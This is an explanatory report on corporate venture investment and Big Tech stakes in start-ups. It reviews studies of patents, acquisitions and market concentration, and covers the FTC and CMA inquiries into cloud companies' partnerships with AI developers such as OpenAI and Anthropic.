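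Benson and Ziedonis find that these purchases of start-ups from the buyers' own portfolios destroyed value for the buyers' shareholders, although the same buyers did well with other start-ups. They suspect that managers were overconfident, or that managers of the venture programme put their own interests first. The result fits poorly with the idea that a stake gives the investor inside knowledge and a cheap option to buy. It fits equally poorly with the idea that investors buy portfolio companies to remove competitors, since shareholders should have gained from that too. But the purchases took place before the large platforms reached their present size, so the result may not apply to them.

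Berger and colleagues compared start-ups that took corporate money with similar ones that took ordinary venture capital, among more than 44,000 start-ups worldwide. They found that corporate backing makes a start-up more likely to be sold, but seldom to the investor. According to the OECD, this is because a well-known backer makes the start-up more visible to other buyers.

Wang's estimate for sales to any company points the other way, but it is weak and changes sign when she allows five years for an outcome. Her tests leave out start-ups that are still private, so any rise in the share that list must come with a fall in the share that are sold or fail. The two studies are easier to reconcile on sales to the investor, since such sales can be rare and still be more likely than they would have been without the stake.

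Wang's data also suggest that corporate investors do not keep start-ups from selling to the investors' competitors. Among sales to listed American companies, the only buyers whose industry she could identify, the buyer was in the same narrow industry as the fund's parent in 11.4% of cases where the fund had invested, compared with 7.1% for all pairings of funds and start-ups. A corporation with firm control over its start-ups would presumably try to prevent such sales. The comparison is rough, though, because funds tend to invest near their parent's business, where the parent's competitors also look for start-ups to buy.

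### More patents or fewer

Economists usually measure innovation by counting a start-up's patents and the later patents that cite them. On this measure, the older evidence favours corporate investors. Chemmanur and colleagues compared 462 companies that had corporate backing and listed between 1980 and 2004 with about 1,700 that had only independent venture backing. Taking account of differences such as size and research spending, they found these gaps:

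| | Three years before listing | First four years from listing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra patents with corporate backing | 26.9% | 44.9% |
| Extra citations per patent | 17.6% | 13.2% |

Matching left the gap in patents almost unchanged, at about 25% before listing and 45% after. Most of the gap in citations was no longer statistically significant. But the researchers had to match companies on their accounts in the year of listing, years after the investors had arrived. By then, corporate money could already have changed a company's size and research budget. A fairer match would use accounts from before the investment, which private companies rarely publish.

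Companies that list on the stock market are the more successful ones. To check whether this distorted the result, Chemmanur and colleagues turned to venture-backed start-ups in general, including those that failed. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. If corporate-backed firms go from two patents a year to five while the others go from one to three, the first group gains three and the second gains two, so the estimated effect is one patent. Start-ups whose first venture round included a corporation pulled ahead slowly, with an extra gain of about 2% in the second year and 7.5% in the fifth, far smaller than the 45% among companies that listed.

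The gains were larger when the start-up and the corporation were in the same industry. After listing, those start-ups produced about 62% more patents than companies backed only by independent funds, compared with 31% more for start-ups whose corporate backer came from another industry. *Harvesting or nurturing?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in green technology, where start-ups innovated more only if the investor's parent had relevant green resources. Corporate funds also kept supporting failing ventures for about two months longer than independent funds did.

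The OECD finds that after their first corporate investment, start-ups file fewer patents than similar start-ups with ordinary venture capital. The drop is largest when the investor comes from a highly digital industry. The corporate-backed start-ups' patents nevertheless receive more citations.

### Why the findings differ

The change of period is an obvious possible explanation. The OECD's database covers companies founded between 2000 and 2025, whereas the listings that Chemmanur and colleagues studied ended in 2004. The industries changed as well. In the older data, corporate backing was associated with more patents in drugs and in computers and electronics, but not in software and internet companies. If corporate money has since moved towards software, that would explain why the advantage disappeared, but not why it became a disadvantage.

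The samples also differ in the investors they cover. Chemmanur and colleagues identified 926 American corporate funds, while the OECD concentrates on programmes that belong to a few large corporations, which might influence their start-ups more than the average corporate investor did in the 1990s. The focus on listed companies probably also exaggerated the older result, since the gap was much smaller among all start-ups.

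The comparison group explains less of the difference between the two studies' results, since both use start-ups with independent venture capital. Timing may matter more. Chemmanur and colleagues' broader test starts at the first venture round, when most companies had few patents, so their patenting could hardly fall. The corporations in the OECD study pick start-ups that already have many. A company that files two patents in a normal year and eight in a very good one will attract more investors after the good year, and its filings will then probably fall whoever invests. Comparing it with start-ups that had an equally good year would remove most of this effect, but matching only on total patents would not.

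Wang compares start-ups that received corporate money with similar ones that found either another investor or none. Including start-ups with no investor will make corporate money look better. This difference in comparison groups is one more reason not to expect her estimates to agree with the OECD's.

Patents have also become a worse measure of software since 2014, when the US Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made many software patents harder to obtain. The ruling affects both corporate-backed and other start-ups, but it could create a gap in patenting between them if corporate investors, especially digital ones, now favour start-ups that depend more on software than the comparison firms do.

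### Less innovation, or innovation for the investor

The OECD offers two explanations for fewer but more cited patents. One is that, as ecosystem investment grows, start-ups fit their work to the investor's products and gradually stop pursuing more independent ideas. The other is that corporations have started to invest for profit and so concentrate on fewer projects with a bigger potential payoff. The first could reflect the investor's control or a start-up's free choice to serve a large customer.

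Patent citations do little to settle the matter. The OECD finds that they rise even on patents that the start-up filed before the corporation invested. A later investment can't improve an invention already described in a patent, so the extra citations must have another cause. The OECD thinks the investment makes the technology more visible. The corporation may also have been good at choosing patents that were about to become important. Or its own engineers may be doing some of the citing, which would fit Ma's finding that parent companies use technology from the start-ups they back.

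Wang's patent test addresses the question of steering more directly, because it separates patents in the parent's field from the rest, and disruptive patents from complementary ones. She counts a patent as disruptive if its text places it in the top tenth for belonging to a fast-changing technology, the kind that tends to replace older ones. Start-ups that took corporate money before Series A filed fewer disruptive patents in the parent's field over the next five years, with no significant fall in the other groups. Start-ups that took late-stage corporate money tended to file more patents outside the parent's field and perhaps a few more complementary ones inside it. This matches what Lemley and Wansley would expect of a company that wants to divert future rivals.

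The detailed patent results are less convincing. Wang estimates that a one-point rise in the chance of early corporate money cuts disruptive patents in the parent's field by 0.052 per start-up, although the average start-up has only 0.037 of them. Complementary patents in the same field fall by 0.43, against an average of 0.40. As with the listings, the size of these effects makes no sense, since both are drops of more than 100%. The complementary estimate misses statistical significance only because it is less precise. The results fit a decline in all research in the parent's field at least as well as a retreat from threatening inventions. When Wang scaled the patent counts another way, the result for disruptive patents also narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Kim and Park's smaller study found more innovation after early corporate funding, so the evidence on young start-ups is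 mixed.

Even a perfect estimate of the change in patents would not show whether a start-up had become less innovative or had shifted its work toward its investor's needs. Two start-ups might each go from ten patents a year to five after a cloud company invests. One has become less innovative because it cut its research staff in half. The other has kept its staff, but half of them now work on making its software run well with the investor's cloud, which makes the start-up more useful to the investor's customers and possibly less useful to other companies' customers.

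Patents also don't show who ends up with the money. The Strategic Management Society's *Dumb money or smart money?*, which summarises a meta-analysis, reports that start-ups capture significantly less value from these deals than the corporations do. That fits Rikap's account of platforms, but it also fits an ordinary deal in which the side with more money and more alternatives gets better terms.

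The OECD's database also holds trademark filings and balance sheets, which could distinguish some of these cases. A start-up that files fewer patents but registers new product names and increases its sales has probably moved its effort from research to products. To learn whether those products work only with the investor's systems, researchers would have to examine the products or the contracts behind them.

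## Statistical studies of competition in whole markets

Comparing backed start-ups with others cannot show how corporate money affects a market, because the money may also change the prospects of start-ups that never received any. Suppose ten start-ups are working on the same product and each has a 30% chance of surviving, so about three should survive. A platform invests in one and raises its chance to 50%. If other investors then lose interest in the other nine and their chances drop to 20%, the expected number of survivors falls to 2.3. A researcher who compared the backed start-up with the others would find a gap of 30 points and attribute all of it to the platform's help, although the platform added only 20 points and the other 10 came from the drop in the other start-ups' chances.

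The investment can also increase competition. If it draws in five more founders by convincing them that large companies will fund or buy such products, and each has a 30% chance of surviving, the expected number of survivors is 4.7 if the original nine are no worse off. Researchers have to compare whole markets to detect either effect. Few have done so for minority stakes, and most of the evidence concerns what happens after a large company buys a start-up outright.

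### Concentration across American industries

In *How do within-industry CVC investments shape industry concentration?*, Mohamed Nuttah, Roma and colleagues (2026) studied stakes that corporations took in start-ups from their own industry, using data on American industries from 2001 to 2019. Concentration was higher where these investments made up a larger share of all investment in the industry.

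In the doctoral thesis *Beyond funding*, which tests the same idea on data up to 2016, Nuttah (2023) gives three reasons to expect this. First, an investor learns which start-ups are worth buying, and its later purchases leave fewer independent firms. Second, it may use a start-up's technology itself, especially where patents give little protection, which would make the start-up less likely to survive. Third, what it learns gives it an advantage over established competitors that don't invest in start-ups. Corporate money also helps new firms enter and grow, but Nuttah expected the three effects to outweigh this.

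The thesis measures concentration in 252 industries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, here calculated from market shares. The average was 0.36, equivalent to a market divided equally among fewer than three companies. Nuttah calculated corporate deals within each industry as a share of all the deals its firms received, and compared that share with concentration two years later. The method follows each industry over time, so permanent differences between, say, software and steel do not affect the result. The link remained when Nuttah left out investments in start-ups that were later sold, so purchases cannot explain all of it. The thesis does not distinguish between the other two mechanisms.

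The size of the effect is unclear. The thesis's main estimate is 0.032 with a standard error of 0.161. It is marked as statistically significant, which is impossible when the error is five times the estimate. A misplaced decimal point in either number would explain the mistake, so the true estimate is probably 0.32 or 0.032. Even if it is 0.32, a typical difference in the share of same-industry deals (one standard deviation, or 0.008) would raise the index by only about 0.003, while concentration rose by about 0.08 over the period for reasons common to all industries. At the highest share in the data, 20%, the index would rise by 0.064, which is a noticeable change. The published article adds three years of data, and EconPapers' *Research Policy* page lists a correction to it, so the final estimate may differ.

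Few industries reach such shares. About 88% of the same-industry deals in the thesis went to computer programming services, drugs and electronic components, and more than 200 of the 252 industries received none. The result is therefore mostly about these three industries, though they include the ones in which Big Tech invests.

Another weakness of the index is that Nuttah calculated it only from the sales of listed companies. It would therefore have left out Uber until the company listed in 2019, however many customers Uber took from others. The corporate share of deals can also mislead. If corporations make five of the 100 deals in an industry and other investors then halve their activity, the corporate share almost doubles even though corporations make no more deals. A retreat by other investors could also leave fewer challengers and raise concentration. Nuttah allows for the total amount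 of investment, which should remove part of this problem.

Concentration could also affect how much companies invest in start-ups. Earlier research on American IT companies found that competition pushes firms to make such investments, which would hide a link between stakes and concentration. But a leading company that is pulling ahead has more cash to invest, which would create a false link. To deal with this, Nuttah used two laws as instruments: the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation, and the JOBS Act of 2012, which made it easier for small firms to raise money. The laws should have mattered more in larger industries and in those that depend on outside finance.

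But the laws probably affected concentration in other ways too, because the JOBS Act made it easier for smaller companies to list, and the index counts only listed companies. Nuttah concedes that the laws were not aimed at particular industries and may be weak instruments. The study is good evidence that same-industry stakes and concentration rise together, but much weaker evidence that the stakes raise concentration.

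### Entry and funding after a Big Tech purchase

Studies of acquisitions have a clearer starting point, the date of the purchase. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann followed about 740 product markets, as Crunchbase classifies them, from 2002 to 2021. They compared markets where one of the five Big Tech companies or IBM had bought a start-up with markets where none of them had. To make the groups similar, they matched markets in the same broad industry whose number of companies had grown at the same rate in the year before the purchase.

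Within five years of the first purchase, the rate of new company entry had dropped by over 20% relative to the comparison markets in the United States and the European Union. Venture funding dropped by 56% in the EU and by more in the United States. The table converts the funding estimates into ratios, where 1 means that the two groups received equal amounts. It covers only markets with data for the whole ten years.

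| Years from the first purchase | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Three before | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Two before | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Year of purchase | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| One after | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Three after | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Five after | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seven after | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In America the advantage was already shrinking before the giants bought anything. Koski and colleagues argue that the two groups moved in parallel before the purchase, but the ratio almost halved between the third and the second year before it. A simple explanation is that the giants buy into fashionable markets, which later fall out of fashion. Matching on the number of companies would not prevent this, because it does not make funding similar.

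The European figures are more convincing because funding did not differ significantly between the groups before the purchase. But it jumped in the year of the purchase, which again suggests that the giants bought when the market was booming. The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Many markets receive no funding in some years, and the researchers seem to have handled this by adding about $1,000 before taking logarithms. A market that goes from nothing to $1 million then counts as having grown a thousandfold.

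Koski and colleagues point out another possible reason for the decline. Investors may have funded several similar start-ups in the hope that a giant would buy one of them. Once it has bought one, the others are worth less, and investors move their money elsewhere. In that case, the prospect of a purchase encouraged the earlier investment, and funding later fell because the competition to be bought was over.

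Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales tested their model of how expected takeovers can leave a new platform with too few users. They found that venture investment in start-ups similar to those Facebook and Google had bought fell compared with investment in markets without such a purchase. The test covers very few deals (seven by Koski and colleagues' count, nine by another paper's), so one or two unusual markets could account for the result.

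Other researchers disagree about what follows a purchase. In studies reviewed by Koski and colleagues, Gugler and colleagues found less entry and less funding after Big Tech purchases, while Prado and Bauer found that funding rose for a few quarters and then returned to normal. Both could be right if investors rush in at first and leave later, as the European column of the table suggests. Eisfeld found that the chance of being bought brings more software start-ups into the market but makes them less varied, a loss that a count of new companies would not show. Affeldt and Kesler found that developers updated and improved their apps less after a Big Tech company bought a competitor.

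### Start-ups close to the giants

*Tech Giants and New Entry Threats*, a 2024 conference paper, followed individual start-ups instead of markets. It compared the text of each start-up's business description with the product descriptions in large companies' annual reports. If the similarity was in the top 10% for that year, it counted the start-up as having entered the large company's territory. It then compared start-ups close to Big Tech with those close to five other large technology companies (Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce), which faced similar business conditions.

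From 2012, start-ups close to the giants became 7 percentage points less likely to raise a second round of venture capital, while those close to the other five became about 6 points more likely, a gap of nearly 13 points. Among start-ups that first raised money between 2012 and 2015, those near the giants were also 14 points more likely to have closed or gone inactive by March 2023 than those near the other five. The start-ups near the giants were no less likely to go public or be bought.

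The funding gap was absent in 2010 and 2011, appeared between 2012 and 2015, and was gone from 2016 to 2018. The researchers suggest that public and official scrutiny may have made the giants behave better. They chose 2012 to 2015 because of events such as Facebook's attempt to buy Snap and its later copying of Snap's features, then confirmed the choice by checking which years showed a gap. This method makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one, although a gap of this size in four successive years is unlikely to be chance.

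The effect was strongest in segments with large network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In segments with small network effects, the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. Kamepalli and colleagues' model predicts this pattern. The researchers also conclude that the effect was concentrated among start-ups without patents, but the evidence is thin. The estimated disadvantage for start-ups with patents was three-quarters as large as for those without, and it may have fallen short of statistical significance only because there were fewer of them (437, compared with 1,502).

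Despite the worse odds, more new start-ups entered the giants' territory than the average technology company's. Purchases by the giants did not systematically reduce entry over the next two years, although one of four estimates showed a significant drop. For the other five large companies, three of four estimates showed one, so if purchases deter entry, the effect is not obviously strongest for Big Tech. Two years may also be too short a period, since the declines in the markets that Koski and colleagues studied took several years to appear.

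Founders may keep starting companies because the giants pay more for them. Among purchases with a known price, the giants' averaged $1.75 billion and other technology companies' averaged $198 million. A 2% chance of selling to a giant is therefore worth $35 million on average, compared with about $20 million for a 10% chance of selling to another technology company. The averages depend heavily on a few very large deals, but start-up investors bet on such deals.

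### When enforcement weakens

Stricter competition policy could help start-ups by stopping established companies from crushing them, or hurt them by making it harder to sell themselves to those companies. Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments*, studied which effect is larger. In 2013 the Department of Justice closed four of its seven antitrust field offices, in Atlanta, Cleveland, Dallas and Philadelphia, to save money. Using a sample of 10,444 start-ups from 2008 to 2017, Zhang compared those that were now farther from the nearest office with those that were not.

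Venture investment in the affected start-ups fell by 17% relative to the others. They attracted fewer investors per round, and each investor put in less. Their chance of going public or being sold fell by 2.1 percentage points, mostly because fewer went public, and they filed 12% to 17% fewer patents. In the affected states, the number of start-ups raising venture capital for the first time fell by about 12% relative to other states.

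The losses were concentrated in industries dominated by a few companies, where funding per start-up fell by 22%. Zhang found no significant change in more competitive industries. This fits with investors expecting dominant companies to behave worse once nobody nearby was watching them. Price fixing alone would not have this effect, since start-ups normally benefit when established companies keep prices high.

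One concern is that the comparison group includes Silicon Valley and New York. If venture capital boomed there after 2013 for other reasons, the rest of the country would seem to fall behind even if closing the field offices had no effect. Zhang shows that funding in the two groups followed similar trends before the closures and that the affected states' economies did not weaken afterwards. Neither check rules out a later boom limited to venture capital.

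The offices mainly investigated cartels and abuses such as driving out competitors, and handled mergers only when they had staff to spare. The study therefore supports stronger policing of how dominant companies behave, but it does not address some venture investors' fear that blocking takeovers would deprive them of buyers.

### From purchases to minority stakes

Buying a stake in a start-up would affect a market in some of the same ways as buying the whole company. Both reveal that a large tech company is interested in a product, and a fund considering a competing start-up may decide that the strongest one has been taken. The signal is probably weaker for a stake, because Google Ventures alone backs over a hundred companies a year. The signal might also attract money, if investors see it as proof that the product has a future.

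Other effects depend on full ownership, because a minority investor cannot simply shut the start-up down or combine the start-up's users and data with its own. Kamepalli and colleagues' explanation is also hard to apply to minority investments, since corporate investors rarely buy the start-ups they back. Unlike a purchase, a minority stake does not pay off founders and early investors and so free money for the next start-up.

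Berger and colleagues found that corporate-backed start-ups are more likely to be bought, though by companies other than the investor. The OECD notes that acquisitions have on average harmed innovation in the start-ups concerned, so a stake might do harm by attracting a buyer. *The Dual Role of CVC Investments in Venture Acquisition*, which examines 221,204 combinations of buyer, corporate investor and start-up, argues that a corporate stake signals quality to the investor's competitors, but that the effect depends on how able the investor seems to retaliate. If competitors hesitate to buy a start-up that a powerful platform has backed, a stake could reduce the number of bidders without any contract restricting them. Koski and colleagues' results would still not apply to most of these sales, because the buyers in their study are the giants themselves.

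The evidence on stakes is also inconsistent. Wang found that corporate money on average helps start-ups to list, which should add competitors to an industry and lower its concentration. But Mohamed Nuttah and colleagues found higher concentration. Their study covers only corporations in the start-up's own industry, which may explain part of the difference. Wang's average includes many investors from other industries, and Wang found smaller benefits when the investor was among the most active in the industry. Start-ups that received no corporate money could account for the rest, since they affect an industry's concentration but not the measured success of the companies that corporations backed.

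## Official inquiries into cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

Statistical studies depend on what companies publish, which seldom includes the contracts that come with a stake. Competition authorities can demand those contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) both obtained agreements and internal papers from the largest cloud companies and the AI developers they had invested in. Both authorities redacted a good deal of this material, but what they published is still the most detailed source on what a minority investor can do inside a company.

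### What the FTC demanded

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it isn't pursuing a particular case. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic. It requested the companies' partnership agreements, the reasons for them, and evidence of how far each investor influenced the developer's products, prices and hiring. It also requested senior managers' documents since January 2022 on exclusivity and privileged access. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, came out in January 2025.

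| Investor and developer | Invested by January 2025 | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

Staff took these figures from the press and company announcements because they could not publish confidential ones. Amazon's first $4 billion came with a promise from Anthropic to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The table does not include any promise attached to Amazon's second $4 billion. Google invested less in Anthropic than Anthropic promised to spend on Google's cloud. The deal was less lopsided than it looks, because Anthropic needed the computing power anyway and could pay for it with other investors' money.

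### The terms of the three partnerships

Amazon and Google received non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft received a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. Staff confirmed that more than one partnership shared revenue. According to press reports, the cloud companies' share extends to developers' direct sales to their own customers. If a developer pays its investor 20% of all revenue, and a customer moves $10 million of business from the investor's cloud to the developer's own service, the investor loses its margin on the sale but still collects $2 million. It therefore has less reason to compete for the customer. Economic models predict that a passive stake in a rival has the same effect.

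At least one cloud company had publicly claimed that its investment and its cloud contract were separate deals, negotiated by separate teams, but the documents suggest otherwise. One company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment. Another paper described the risk as small, because the company could resell the computers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. Common Wealth's "double dip" was therefore part of the plan in at least one of these deals.

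Some agreements gave the investor's executives a right to consult with or advise the developer. Others required parity, under which the investor's cloud customers must get the same treatment as the developer's own. One cloud company sought parity on the timing of new models, features, prices, sales commissions and marketing. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud, and it could not offer substantially better models to customers who came to it directly. A parity clause stops a developer from using its best products to win customers away from its investor, though not from selling through rival clouds.

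The investors also received business and technical information from their partners. At least one received weekly revenue figures and customer updates. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's. All three cloud companies build their own AI models, so this information went to competitors. One respondent discussed in its papers the danger that a cloud company would clone its partner's research.

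Two of the internal papers suggest opposite effects on competition. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests that the stake helped it enter the market. At another, executives agreed that it made little sense to spend on both the partner and their own models. If they acted on this, the stake reduced the investor's own effort to compete, as models of passive stakes predict. But the companies sell their own models today, so any pause was temporary.

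The developers also received discounts larger than some that cloud companies advertise, although staff could not tell whether other big customers had privately negotiated equally good ones. They got engineering help, a say in the design of Amazon's and other partners' chips, and access to the largest clouds' business customers.

### Three concerns and no finding

Staff named three areas to watch, the first of which was access to computers. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might withhold scarce chips from others. One company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. In another paper, the complaint was that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount. These papers describe a shortage but do not show a cloud company turning away a developer to protect its partner.

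The second concern was that AI developers would find it hard to switch cloud providers. Software written for one kind of chip often has to be rewritten for another, and the chips that Amazon and Google design are available only through their own clouds. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Long spending commitments make switching harder still. The third concern was that investors could use their partners' confidential information to build competing products.

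The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had collected evidence only from the five companies, so they could not measure the effect on other developers, cloud providers or customers. Commissioners also disagreed about the list of concerns. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, dissented in part, and Melissa Holyoak joined his dissent.

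To protect secrets, staff usually attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it. The weekly revenue figures may come from one contract and the parity clause from another. A composite of all the terms may therefore be harsher than any of the three actual partnerships.

### The British test: material influence

The CMA had the narrower task of deciding whether each partnership counted as a merger. British merger law applies when two businesses "cease to be distinct", which can happen without a takeover. The CMA recognises three levels of control. An investor with a majority of the votes has a controlling interest. An investor that can determine the company's commercial policy without a majority has de facto control. An investor that can only sway that policy has material influence, the lowest level that counts. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

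The CMA's power to act also depends on a deal's size and timing. When it examined Anthropic's partnerships, the target needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK. The CMA normally has four months to act once a deal is complete and public.

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), its first AI case, the CMA explained how a supply contract could give a cloud company material influence over a developer without any shares. The contract would have to make the developer so dependent that the cloud company could sway its commercial policy, for example through exclusivity or limits on how the developer sells its technology. Microsoft's deal with Mistral, a French developer, fell far short of this. Microsoft had bought €15 million of a €120 million bond issue, and its bonds would convert into less than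 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral bought most of its computing from other companies and also sold its models through Amazon.

| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Failed the size tests |
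| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No later step up to control |

Google's partnership with Anthropic was a harder case than Mistral. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a side letter, first signed in October 2022, that entitled Google to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could give an investor influence. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not always match Google's. Anthropic bought most of its computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from others. The CMA found that the two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but saw no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in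 setting its commercial policy.

Amazon, as Anthropic's main cloud provider, had more to offer the company, but the CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over it. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any goods or services the CMA could identify. Only the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* mentions that Amazon had to be told first if anyone sought control of Anthropic, with time to make a counteroffer. Corporate investors often ask for such notice of takeover bids.

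In 2024, Microsoft hired the core team of the AI developer Inflection and obtained access to its intellectual property without buying the company. The law firm Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024) explains that the CMA treated this as the acquisition of a business because the know-how had moved with the people. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had little presence in Britain. Oddly, this deal fell under merger control, while investments of billions of dollars in Anthropic did not.

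Parliament has since widened the size test. Since January 2025, the CMA can also review a deal if one party has at least a third of some UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, even if the other party sells very little in the UK. The new test might have covered Amazon's deal, but the CMA would still have had to show material influence.

### How much Microsoft could make OpenAI do

OpenAI is the only one of these developers over which the CMA found that a cloud company had material influence. Microsoft admitted that it had held this influence since 2019. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains why the authority could not act on this influence alone. The CMA saw no reason to investigate in 2019, since OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline had passed. The CMA could then act only if Microsoft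 had since gained de facto control.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began asking about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. Microsoft appears less powerful in the documents from the inquiry than in many accounts of that episode. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and afterwards Microsoft had almost no direct contact with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and his colleagues. Its job offers put real pressure on the board, and Altman might not have returned without them. But OpenAI's staff and executives organised the petition for his return, and the views on the new board that Microsoft passed on through Altman were not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor in these events but not their driver.

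The evidence of Microsoft's everyday influence over OpenAI is stronger. In early 2023 OpenAI proposed to work with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. OpenAI discussed the idea with Microsoft, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Microsoft's control of computing also made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA had documents that point to a refusal to deal with the investor's rivals, which is one of the clearest signs that an investor has control.

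Other examples suggest that OpenAI kept some independence from Microsoft. OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that. OpenAI also launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own customers and connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's equivalent. Under the contracts, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, which fits poorly with Common Wealth's account of Microsoft redirecting OpenAI's research in 2022.

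The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but could not control its policy. This conclusion relied heavily on a change the two companies had announced six weeks earlier, in January 2025. Until then, Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing. Under the new terms, OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it, and could build its own, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies build on its models.

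The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page shows that the authority formally opened its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work. The companies changed their terms during those months, so the CMA assessed a looser partnership than the one that had prompted its concern. The decision also states that the finding of no merger does not rule out competition problems.

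OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it described ways Microsoft could control five critical inputs, and gave examples of Microsoft using them. By then OpenAI was negotiating for looser terms and gained from making Microsoft look overbearing, whereas in 2023 it had gained from seeming independent, so the internal papers from the time of the events deserve more weight than either statement.

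### The search case and shared directors

American authorities came closest to breaking up one of these relationships in an antitrust case about Google's search engine. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department asked the judge to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, such as Anthropic, that might compete with search. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would help OpenAI and Microsoft. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing evidence that a forced sale might have unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

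The judge's September 2025 ruling barred exclusive contracts for distributing Google's Gemini AI app but left Google's existing stakes alone, which makes sense if the shares carry no votes. The CMA had redacted the size of Google's stake in Anthropic, but court filings from the case, obtained by *The New York Times*, showed that it was 14%, with a cap of 15%.

The American ban on competitors sharing directors was a simpler tool. According to the FTC, one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The two companies were hard to call competitors for most of that time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022 and Microsoft first listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report.

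Microsoft then obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023, and gave it up in July 2024 while the authorities were looking into the partnership. The ban mentions directors and officers, not observers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a company could not get around the ban by sending an observer instead. That reading would close a gap that Lemley and Wansley wanted lawmakers to fix. But the ban applies to people, so it doesn't stop one company from owning shares in several competitors.

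### The partnerships in December 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI and Microsoft put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, and the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI received 26%. New funding has since diluted these holdings. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion round at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which would have reduced a 27% stake to about 23.5% if its holder bought nothing in the round. Many accounts still give Microsoft 49% of OpenAI, but that figure came from press reports in early 2023 and referred to a share of future profits up to a cap, not to votes.

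Amazon, which already backed Anthropic, promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Each company has thus agreed to back its first partner's main rival, and neither developer depends on a single backer.

Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights in stages. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI's new products normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first.

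Anthropic's securities filings for its November 2026 listing contain the most detail on investors that are also suppliers. Amazon was due to hold 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, while an entity belonging to the founders was due to hold 50.1% of the voting power. However, Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. The two figures for Amazon are hard to reconcile unless the cap counts shares differently.

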